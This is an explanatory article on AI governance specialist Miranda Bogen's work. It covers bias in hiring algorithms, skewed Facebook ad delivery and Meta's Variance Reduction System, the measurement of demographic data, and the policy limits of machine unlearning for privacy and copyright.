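# Miranda Bogen on AI governance practice and the policy limits of machine unlearning

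## Who Miranda Bogen is, and her 2018 report on hiring algorithms

Miranda Bogen is a specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) governance and the founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil society organisation. Her published work, most of it co-authored, covers hiring software, the automated delivery of online advertisements, the assessment of AI systems, and machine unlearning. Machine unlearning is a loose family of methods meant to remove the effect of chosen data from an AI model or to keep chosen content out of its output.

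Bogen studied political science and Middle Eastern and North African studies at UCLA, then took a master's degree in law and diplomacy at Tufts University. By 2018 she was a senior policy analyst at Upturn, a Washington non-profit that works on equity and justice in digital technology. She later moved to Meta, where she was policy lead on fairness and equity and policy manager on AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her ITIF speaker biography, *Miranda Bogen*, says her work there included large-scale efforts to measure and reduce bias in the company's products.

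CDT launched the AI Governance Lab in 2023 with Bogen as director and Kevin Bankston, another former Meta employee, as senior advisor. She told IAPP that more or less everyone can agree on high-level concepts in theory, but that "what that ends up looking like in implementation" determines whether a rule holds developers to account. She wanted the Lab to move the debate on to those details and to give advocates the kind of technical expertise that people tend to look for only inside the companies. She still holds the post. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a conference notice of 26 November, lists her as founding director and chief technologist.

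### Models, protected attributes and disparate impact

A model here is a program that turns a description of something into a prediction. A hiring model, for example, might turn a résumé into a score. Its parameters are numbers that determine how much each feature of the résumé counts. A training procedure adjusts them automatically until the model's outputs match a set of past examples, called the training data, as closely as possible. Any pattern in those examples, fair or unfair, tends to end up in the parameters.

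A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law limits as a basis for treating people differently. The central US statute for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws protect older workers and people with disabilities. Lawyers usually read Title VII as banning both overt discrimination (disparate treatment) and practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification (disparate impact).

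In a disparate impact case, the complainant first shows that a practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer can respond that the practice is a business necessity, for instance because a test measures the ability to do the job. The complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose. Complaints about hiring software often allege disparate impact because the software seldom has an explicit rule about race or sex.

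### How Rieke and Bogen studied the tools

Bogen wrote her best-known work on hiring algorithms with Aaron Rieke, a lawyer and managing director at Upturn. In *Help Wanted*, Rieke and Bogen (2018) surveyed the predictive tools then on sale to US employers and examined how each would affect equity in hiring. They attended industry conferences, read the technical research, and studied the features and interfaces of the main products. They also reviewed the vendors' marketing, public statements and documentation.

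An outsider can usually tell which system runs a company's application portal, but employers plug other products into it, customise them, and use different ones for different jobs in the same firm. Rieke and Bogen therefore did not try to map which employers used which tools, and could not say which tools were more common in low-wage hiring. They asked readers to treat the products as archetypes. Vendors' own tests for bias were also nearly always private, so Rieke and Bogen could describe how a tool worked and reason about its effects, but could not measure outcomes.

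### The four stages of hiring

Hiring, on their account, is a funnel of small decisions, and software does a different job at each point in it.

Sourcing is everything an employer does to attract applicants. ZipRecruiter, a job board, let employers give an applicant a "thumbs up". Its algorithm then looked for similar jobseekers, prompted them to apply, and marked their applications with a "great match" badge. It treated people as more similar if they had applied for many of the same jobs. The tool therefore predicted whether an employer would like a candidate, which is different from predicting whether the candidate could do the work. The company claimed that its algorithm doubled the share of applicants who got a thumbs up, from one in six to one in three. Rieke and Bogen suspected that part of the gain came from showing the post less to people the algorithm rated as poor matches.

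Bias gets in here through clicks. A woman who doubts her qualifications and clicks on junior posts will come to see fewer senior ones. Another woman may click on management jobs all day and still see fewer of them than a comparable man, because the system groups her with women who clicked on junior posts. (Advertising platforms raise a related problem, since the platform's own software helps to decide who sees a job ad.)

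At the screening stage, employers sort applications. Ideal, a résumé-screening product, graded each applicant from A to D based on the employer's past screening and hiring decisions. In effect, it predicted what the employer's own recruiters would have done, including the effects of any prejudices they had. Rieke and Bogen point out that many employers run diversity programmes precisely to change those patterns. Ranking candidates can also disadvantage a group even when pass rates are equal. Suppose black and white candidates pass an assessment at the same rate, but the black candidates who pass score slightly lower on average. Recruiters who start at the top of the list will reach them later and, over time, hire fewer of them.

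The report's main example for interviews is HireVue. In 2018, HireVue took recorded video answers and extracted signals such as facial expression, eye contact, tone and word choice. It compared them with the answers of successful current employees and gave each candidate a score from 0 to 100 that was supposed to reflect job performance. Speech recognition can do badly with regional and non-native accents, and facial analysis can struggle with the faces of darker-skinned women. Better data might fix both problems. The report also gives weight to a deeper complaint, that nobody has shown a credible causal link between a facial expression and doing a job well, so a candidate may lose points for a visible disability or a speech impediment.

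Selection covers background checks and the job offer. Oracle sold employers a tool that predicted how likely a candidate was to accept an offer, and updated the prediction as the employer changed the salary, bonus and stock options. Personnel data contain many clues to a worker's race and social position. If women or workers of colour have accepted less in the past, the tool can predict that they will accept less again. Many states and cities had begun to bar questions about salary history for this reason, but employers don't need to ask those questions if the tool's predictions are accurate enough.

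### How a model finds a stand-in

Hiring software can be biased even if it ignores race and sex, as vendors often said theirs did when people raised worries about bias. In a made-up example, 1,000 equally able people, half men and half women, applied to a firm in past years, and its recruiters hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The firm deletes every mention of sex from the résumés and trains a model to predict who got hired. High-school lacrosse appears on 200 of the résumés, 180 from men and 20 from women, and nothing else in the files helps to tell the sexes apart.

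Lacrosse played no part in anyone's decision, but 38 of those 200 people got the job (36 men and 2 women), a rate of 19%, compared with 112 of the other 800, or 14%. The training data has no column for sex, but it does have one for lacrosse. Counting lacrosse in an applicant's favour makes the predictions fit past decisions better, so training adjusts the parameters to do that.

The same mix of people applies again, and the firm interviews the 200 with the highest scores, 180 men and 20 women. The recruiters had favoured men by two to one, but the shortlist favours them by nine to one because the cut-off turns a five-point difference in score into an interview or a rejection.

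Rieke and Bogen report that one résumé-screening company found its model treating the name "Jared" and high-school lacrosse as strong signals of success. They also describe an employer that wanted its staff to stay longer and found that distance from work was the best predictor of tenure. Distance also correlated strongly with race. An employer can drop lacrosse without making its predictions worse, but distance may well affect how long people stay, and dropping it would make the predictions less accurate. They conclude that some predictors of success may be so closely tied to a protected attribute that adjusting the model will not be enough.

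### What "by default" means

The central claim of *Help Wanted* is that bias will arise in predictive hiring tools "by default" unless somebody takes active measures against it. Vendors ordinarily train these tools on examples of success that employers supply from their appraisals, promotions or past hires. Those records are poor. Rieke and Bogen cite a McKinsey finding that only 14% of executives believe they can tell their companies' high performers from the low ones, and other research has found race and gender bias in performance ratings. Without measures to prevent it, a tool will reproduce what is in the records. Tools that keep learning from users' clicks can make the bias worse, since people can only click on the candidates they are shown.

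Some vendors did take measures against bias. Pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played short computer games, said it tested its models for differences by gender and race and adjusted them when it found any. In May 2018 it published the source code of its testing tool, but it did not open the models it built for employers to independent auditors. Bogen and Rieke welcomed such steps but found no vendor that appeared to test for effects by religion, national origin, disability or sexual orientation. Their argument that bias arises "by default" rests on how the tools work and on a handful of known failures. This is persuasive evidence that the tools tend toward bias, but it does not show how much, which would have taken data that only vendors and employers had.

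Rieke and Bogen also argue that hiring tools rarely decided whom to hire, contrary to the usual picture, but often rejected people long before anyone made that decision. Employers could set both Pymetrics and HireVue to automatically reject anyone below a threshold, and Mya, a recruiting chatbot, could discourage a "poor-fit" candidate from applying. HireVue, like many vendors, told critics that its software only informed human recruiters, but a recruiter may never have considered the candidates it rejected automatically.

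### The law in 2018 and what the authors recommended

Rieke and Bogen thought US employment law was poorly suited to these problems. Title VII binds employers and employment agencies, and a software vendor can argue that it is neither. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer should "validate" a selection test, largely by showing that its results correlate with job performance. Machine-learning tools are built to find correlations, so the lacrosse model would pass such a test if the firm's appraisals favoured men as its recruiters did. Enforcement depends mostly on individual complaints, yet many jobseekers do not know that a tool has judged them, and those who do can seldom get the evidence. Someone who never saw a job because a matching tool passed them over may not count as an "applicant" under the federal record-keeping rules.

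Bogen and her co-author wanted employers to disclose which vendors and predictive features they use. They wanted vendors to look for bias in their tools, explain how they do so, and let independent auditors check. They asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, to consider new regulations or at least report on whether its guidance still works. They also wanted regulators and researchers to debate again what "validation" means, and job boards and advertising platforms, which they thought lagged behind the makers of assessments, to look for bias in their own systems.

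### The case for the algorithm

People discriminate too, and vendors cite this in favor of their tools. *Help Wanted* cites a 2017 analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues that pooled field experiments on hiring from 1989 to 2015. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified African Americans and 24% more than Latinos, and the researchers found no improvement over time for African Americans. A flawed model could still be an improvement over human decisions this biased.

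Rieke and Bogen grant this, but answer that vendors are usually talking about the prejudice of individual recruiters, which is only one source of unequal outcomes. If a firm rewards ambition in men and punishes it in women, its records will show men as the better employees. A preference for elite universities favours people who went to good schools. Software that applies such a standard evenly removes the recruiter's whims but keeps the standard. Rieke and Bogen did see promise in some products, including a LinkedIn feature that re-ranked search results so that each page reflected the proportion of women among the qualified candidates. But they were not convinced that the safeguards of 2018 would make hiring more equitable on balance. Bogen kept to this position in *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, an article she wrote alone for *Harvard Business Review*, where she argued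 that most hiring algorithms will "drift toward bias by default" and that only tools designed to tackle deeper disparities offer any hope of doing better.

Field experiments had measured human discrimination, but Rieke and Bogen had no comparable measurements for the hiring tools. Their work therefore can't show whether a given tool discriminates more than the recruiters it assists, though it makes a strong case for opening the tools to inspection.

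### Audits and lawsuits since then

New York City's Local Law 144, a 2021 law, requires audits of AI-powered hiring tools. Penalties are up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva write that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. Connecticut has instead addressed employers' liability. Since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, its SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

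*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a large maker of personnel software, concerns whether the vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his claim that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination, so that other applicants could join. In June 2026 a judge also let claims under California law go ahead because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

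More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination collective, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. That may be true, and it reflects the difficulty Rieke and Bogen described in 2018, that an applicant who hears nothing back cannot know what happened to the application.

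Workday also makes a weaker-looking argument, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a case like this because employers turned them down, so they would report similar outcomes whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for all applicants, older and younger, with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in the pre-trial exchange of evidence contain no ages. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear Workday's motion on 9 March 2027, together with the plaintiffs' request to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

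## Skewed ad delivery on Facebook, Meta's correction and the use of demographic data

In ad targeting, an online advertiser chooses who may see an ad, for example every adult in North Carolina. In ad delivery, the platform's software decides which of those people do see it. Until 2019, public debate about discrimination focused mostly on targeting, because reporters had shown in 2016 that they could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In March 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting by age, sex or ZIP code. The settlement did not restrict delivery, which matters more when audiences are broad because the software has more people to choose from.

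### How the auction picks an audience

Each time a user scrolls to an empty ad slot, Facebook runs an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as a click, plus a score for the ad's quality. Machine-learning models produce the estimate and the quality score. Most advertisers set a budget and let the platform bid for them.

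Suppose a sawmill and a supermarket both advertise jobs, each bids $5 per click, and their ads have the same quality score. The model predicts a 1% chance that a certain woman will click the sawmill's ad and a 2% chance that she will click the supermarket's. The bids are then worth 5 cents and 10 cents, so she sees the supermarket's ad. If the model makes similar predictions for most women, the sawmill will end up advertising mainly to men without having asked to.

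Prices can also skew delivery. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose a larger share of auctions for women than for men, even if the model predicts that both are equally likely to click.

### The 2019 experiments

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens in practice. Bogen and Rieke, both then at Upturn, were among the six authors. The team had no access to Facebook's systems, so it spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads as an ordinary customer. In most experiments the ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and targeting, and differed only in their content.

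Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, based on users' profiles, and how many views came from each region, but it gives no figures for race. The researchers therefore took North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race, and built an audience of 400,000 white voters from two media markets (Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham) and 400,000 Black voters from four others. When Facebook reported a view in Raleigh, they could count it as a view by a white user. A second audience swapped the regions, so they could tell a regional difference from a racial one. About 10% of views fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign these to either group.

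The researchers first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Its audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach.

Then they varied the content, using one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. When the ads had only a link, with a blank image and no text, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but once the pictures were added, the bodybuilding ad went to an audience of over 75% men and the cosmetics ad to one of over 90% women.

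One possible explanation was that men and women had reacted differently to the first showings and the software had adjusted delivery to their clicks. To test this, the researchers took five pictures of stereotypical interest to men and five of interest to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. When aimed at all US adults, the "male" squares reached an audience that was about 60% men and the "female" squares one that was about 45% men, much the same as the visible versions. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and steered the ads accordingly. The test does not show how the software came to associate certain pictures with men or women, but it may well have been through other users' past clicks.

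The job ads covered eleven occupations, each with five different photographs. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white, while ads for janitors reached one that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Housing ads showed little skew by sex, but the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51% to over 72% depending on the property. Ads for inexpensive houses for sale had the highest share of white users, and ads for luxury rentals had the lowest.

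The racial figures are somewhat less secure for jobs than for housing, because the researchers ran the housing ads on both versions of the audience but the job ads on only one. Ali and colleagues also stress that they measured their own ads, not job ads in general, and that they optimised for clicks. They call the result "skew" and leave it to lawyers to say when skew is unlawful discrimination. But the gap between identically targeted ads for lumber and janitor jobs is far too large to be due to chance, and advertiser competition cannot explain it, since both ads competed with the same advertisers for the same people.

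The findings undercut two of Facebook's positions. The company had told a court in an earlier case that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." When the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused it of housing discrimination in March 2019, Facebook replied that the agency had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part. After the study came out, Facebook asked the researchers to label their racial figures as estimates, and they did.

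### The 2022 settlement

HUD's case passed to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022 and filed an agreed settlement the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta (formerly Facebook) denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. This tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers without considering age, sex or ZIP code, but Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues had found that its audiences were still demographically biased.

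Meta's main commitment was to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that would bring the mix of people who see a housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it.

This baseline ignores how interested people are. Meta's paper gives the example of women who click less on physics jobs because they have had fewer role models in physics. A delivery system that follows their clicks perpetuates that disadvantage. But if one group really is less interested in an opportunity, spreading the ad evenly may displace ads that its members would have found more useful. For housing, the parties agreed to use the eligible audience as the baseline, and the paper leaves the longer-term question open. I think the case for ignoring interest is strongest in housing, where an irrelevant ad does little harm and there is a long history of exclusion.

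### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system first calculates a baseline from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw.

The ad then runs without correction for a fixed number of impressions (single showings of the ad). After that, the system counts the impressions by sex, age and estimated race. Sex and age come from users' profiles, while Meta estimates race statistically from surname and ZIP code. Meta adds random noise to all the counts so that nobody can use them to identify an individual.

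If the counts differ from the baseline, a controller adjusts the ad's standing in the auction for the next batch of impressions, raising it for some users relative to others. The controller receives a numerical summary of each user's past behaviour, but never anyone's sex or race. Meta trained it in simulations to find which adjustments, for which summaries, tend to bring the totals back to the baseline. The system then counts again and repeats the cycle until the ad stops running.

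Meta concedes that these summaries probably correlate with demographic traits to some degree, and the corrections could not work otherwise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the traits directly.

The measure of success is the variance, which is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the baseline (E) and its share of the impressions delivered (D):

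Variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|

In an invented example, the baseline for an apartment ad is 50% white, 20% Black, 20% Hispanic and 10% other. Of the ad's first 1,000 impressions, 620 go to white users, 130 to Black users, 160 to Hispanic users and 90 to others. The gaps are 12, 7, 4 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 24. The variance is half that, 12%, meaning that 120 impressions went to the wrong group. If the next 1,000 impressions match the baseline, the variance for the whole run is still 6%. To reach zero, the system would have to overcorrect and give white users only 380 of the second 1,000.

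Ads with few impressions are therefore harder to correct. With a batch size of 15, the system gets 1,000 chances to adjust an ad with 15,000 impressions, but only ten for an ad with 150. Smaller batches would allow more adjustments but weaken the privacy protection.

### Targets, reported results and Bogen's part

In January 2023 the parties agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, list the targets:

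| Variance | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper by Meta's engineers, reports significant improvements in simulations and live tests. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, checks compliance. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case. Imana and colleagues explain that Guidehouse only recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, and runs no test ads that might show whether those totals are right.

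Bogen had moved to Meta before the company published its account of the system. She is the first of nine authors on the technical paper and one of twelve on the engineers' paper. She also co-wrote a 2021 Meta report on how the company estimates race to study fairness. These credits show that she helped explain the work, but not how much of the system she designed.

### What outside tests found

Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, so Imana and colleagues could switch it on or off by choosing whether to declare an ad as housing. They ran pairs of identical ads and declared only one of each pair. Because advertisers must declare real housing ads, they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad had a budget of $20, and they made 36 comparisons, half by race and half by sex.

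Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. This weakens the method, because those ads will then look close to the baseline almost automatically. But the researchers also checked how many people from each group Meta had matched to real accounts. Black users made up 43% of the matches, compared with 42% of the estimated baseline, and men made up 45% of both. These similar figures make it much more likely that the system does what the settlement requires.

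The correction also reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12.02%. Both groups saw less of the hair product ad in four of six comparisons. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, where the groups become more equal but nobody gains. Meta's technical paper had noted that the adjustments do not necessarily change what advertisers pay. That may be true of a single auction, but these tests suggest that costs rise overall.

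Part of the problem is the settlement's terms. The targets are based on impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance if the baseline were evenly split between men and women. The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of ads, which account for 78.9% of all impressions. The rules would allow this, though the researchers do not show that Meta has done it.

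As an alternative, they divided each $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and ran a separate campaign for each group. Nearly all of these split campaigns reached more people in every group than VRS did, so making delivery fairer doesn't have to bring the extra cost. However, split campaigns require somebody to sort users by race and sex before the ads run, which Meta designed VRS to avoid.

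Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has no binding targets. The hair product ad reached an audience that was 43–44% Black when declared as a housing ad, 55–60% when declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no declaration. A test of one ad on three audiences cannot settle how well the voluntary version works, but the result is a bad sign because the 2019 study found some of its largest skews in job ads.

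Court supervision was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### Why fairness checks need sensitive data

All of these measurements depend on knowing, or guessing, people's sex and race. Meta's technical paper describes the lack of racial data as an obstacle the company had to overcome before it could build VRS. Many companies have the same problem and face inconsistent requirements under US law.

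*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) compared how demographic data is collected in employment, credit and health care. Larger employers must report the race and sex of their workforce to the federal government. Mortgage lenders must collect such data on applicants, but the law generally barred lenders from asking about race for other kinds of consumer credit. A bank could therefore use recorded data to check its mortgage decisions for discrimination, but had to estimate applicants' race to check its car loans. In health care, some insurers chose to collect or infer the data, though there was no general requirement to. The paper found few clear, generally accepted principles behind these differences.

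Bogen returned to the problem after leaving Meta, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's report *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024). It offers guidance and case studies on methods ranging from those that use direct access to demographic data to those that require no new data collection.

The most direct way to collect demographic data is to ask people for it, which also lets them describe themselves. But some will decline or give a false answer, particularly if they suspect that the company will use the information against them. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. The company could then leak or misuse the data. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, notes that knowing people's protected attributes can also expose an organisation to liability if it uncovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it.

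Inferring people's demographics avoids having to ask for them but introduces errors. Meta's method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and updates it using where the person lives. As a simplified example with two groups, suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If someone with that surname lives in a ZIP code that is home to 0.04% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population, the odds that the person is Black are four to one, a probability of 80%.

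For 100 people like this, the best estimate is 80 Black and 20 white. But Meta assigns each person to the most likely group if its probability is at least 50%, so all 100 would count as Black. Such errors can hide a real disparity or distort the correction. Guidehouse acknowledged that the threshold could affect the results, but accepted 50% as standard practice. Adding up the probabilities instead would avoid this error, but not errors in the probabilities themselves.

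Aggregate methods report only totals for a group. The 2019 outside study used regions to stand in for race, while Meta adds noise to its own counts. Totals reveal less about individuals, but noise distorts small numbers more, so the results are least reliable for ads with few viewers and for small groups. Noise also makes the system harder to audit, because Meta can attribute any disagreement with an outsider's figures to it. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta has published neither the batch size nor the strength of the privacy protection.

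The privacy objection is that a company should not create new records of people's race to treat them fairly. Privacy and civil rights experts advised Meta against collecting, holding or inferring race in a form that could identify individuals, and it designed VRS accordingly. Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise protects much here, because BISG is public and anyone with a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate. This is a good reply for BISG estimates, but a much weaker one where people have stated their race themselves, since a leak would then reveal something an outsider could not calculate.

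Most other protected attributes have no equivalent of BISG. The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability and family status, but the settlement required Meta to correct delivery only for sex and estimated race. To extend the correction to disability, for example, Meta would have to ask users about it or infer it from their behaviour. Many people would object more strongly to either than to an estimate of their race based on their surname.

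## The paper on what machine unlearning can and cannot do for policy

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have a company delete their personal data, with exceptions, such as when keeping the data serves the public interest or certain kinds of research. This is called the right to erasure, or often the right to be forgotten. A company can find and delete a person's records in a customer database. It is much less clear what the company must do if it has already trained an AI model on those records.

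*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning can sometimes help but is not a general-purpose way to make a model comply with the law. Bogen is one of six people listed as first authors, and she wrote the paper with more than thirty co-authors from computer science, law and policy. A revised version (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

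The paper concerns generative models, which produce text or images. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each example, so what the model learns from one person's data is spread across many parameters and mixed with what it learns from everyone else's. The model therefore has no separate record of that person to delete, unlike the notes an AI assistant may store about its user. Computer scientists often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, but this is still disputed. If it does, deleting a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme remedy, because the model also reflects data from at least thousands of other people.

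Machine unlearning began as a search for something less drastic. Cooper and colleagues counted 810 research papers on it by 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Only about 13% mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Researchers had also started to propose unlearning for copyright and safety, and they were using the word for both removal and output suppression, which have quite different results.

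### Removal

Removal means ensuring that chosen data had no influence on a model's parameters. The surest method is to delete the data from the training set, which can be searched like a database, and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard" because the new model was never trained on the deleted data. But it requires a full training run, and thousands of people may ask for deletion at different times.

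A company could save up the requests until it next retrains. Experts discussed this at a July 2025 meeting with data protection regulators, summarised in *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025). One expert thought companies might be reluctant to do this, because removing a lot of data can make a model worse and because developers may come to update old models more often than they build new ones.

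Structural removal makes retraining less expensive by limiting how much has to be retrained. In one design, the developer splits the training data into ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The guarantee of removal is as strong as with full retraining, but the developer has to choose the design before training, so it cannot be added to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3. It is also still very expensive for models of that size.

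Approximate methods skip the retraining and adjust the existing parameters to produce a model statistically similar to one that never trained on the data. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that the result will be close enough with a given probability, but the proof depends on assumptions that real systems do not always meet.

All these methods need a list of the examples to remove, which can be hard to draw up. If a woman asks a company to remove her photographs, the company must decide whether to include family pictures and street scenes where she is in the background. It must then find them all, probably with software that makes mistakes.

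Even a perfect list would cover only what is in the data. Latent information is not in the training data, but a model can produce or infer it from patterns it learned. Suppose one record shows that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another shows that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but no record contains that information, so there is nothing to delete.

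### Output suppression

Output suppression makes a model, or the system around it, less likely to show chosen content, regardless of what the model has learned. A developer can train the model further to avoid the content, or edit its parameters directly. Both methods make the content rarer but can't rule it out, because nobody fully understands how the parameters produce a given output. The experts at the 2025 meeting also warned that, as a side effect, suppressing knowledge about bioweapons might make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays.

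Other methods leave the model unchanged. An input filter blocks certain requests, and an output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. A developer can also use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to tell the model to avoid a subject. These measures cost far less than retraining, and they can cover a broad idea, such as a cartoon character, as well as particular records. But filters miss things, and users find ways around them. Filters also work on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, only if the person running it chooses to install them.

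Strictly speaking, a model behind a filter has not unlearned anything, and Cooper and colleagues think suppression is closer to the ordinary training that makes models behave as developers want than to unlearning. But according to Gray and Smith, the experts agreed that most developers relied on suppression filters and that none routinely used retraining or approximate removal to unlearn data.

### Four mismatches

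The first version of the paper describes four mismatches between these methods and the aims people have for them.

Suppressing a model's outputs cannot replace removing the data. If a law forbids training on certain records, a company that trains on them has still broken the law, even if it then keeps the model from outputting them.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. A company may delete every example that contains a certain phone number and retrain from scratch, but a model trained on many other phone numbers could still produce that one. This is a rather weak practical worry, because a model given the area code has a one in ten million chance of guessing the other seven digits, and nothing would indicate to the user that the guess was right. The example is more convincing if the numbers follow a pattern the model can learn, such as an office assigning extensions by room number.

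A model is also distinct from its outputs. Suppose a company retrains a model without one man's records but keeps those of many similar people, who all agreed to the use of their data. A user types in the man's age, address and other public details and asks about his health. The model combines these with patterns it learned from the others and answers correctly. The man's privacy has suffered even though the company deleted everything it held about him. This is a much stronger example than the phone number, because drawing such inferences is what the model is for. Deleting the other people's records as well might prevent it, but they never asked for that, and the model would get worse.

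Finally, people can use the same model output for different purposes. An explanation of a chemical reaction may help a student pass an exam or help someone else make a poison. No change to the model or its filters can block one of these uses and allow the other, because the text is the same.

### Privacy, copyright and safety

These mismatches matter differently in each area of law. In privacy law, the right remedy depends largely on the person's complaint. If a company used her data without consent, removal may fully resolve the complaint, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. If she is worried about what strangers can find out, suppression matters more. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, which is hard to meet if each request requires retraining a large model.

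Some legal precedent supports accepting suppression. In 2019, the EU's highest court held that Google could satisfy erasure requests by hiding links from people in the EU who searched for the requester's name. It did not require Google to hide the links worldwide, or necessarily to delete the underlying information. But a court might well be stricter with an AI company, because the company has trained on the data itself, while a search engine points to pages that other people have published.

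US copyright law protects a particular drawing or paragraph but not the ideas in it, and a court may find infringement if a new work is "substantially similar" to a protected one. No formula can decide whether two works are that similar, so no filter can apply the test reliably. Removal can also prevent lawful uses. Copyright permits some copying as fair use, for example in a parody, and a model that was never trained on the original may be unable to parody it.

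Removing a copyright owner's images from training data can also fail to keep a protected character out of a model's outputs. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws a recognisable one when asked, because people had taken and freely licensed their own photographs of him, for instance at Disney World.

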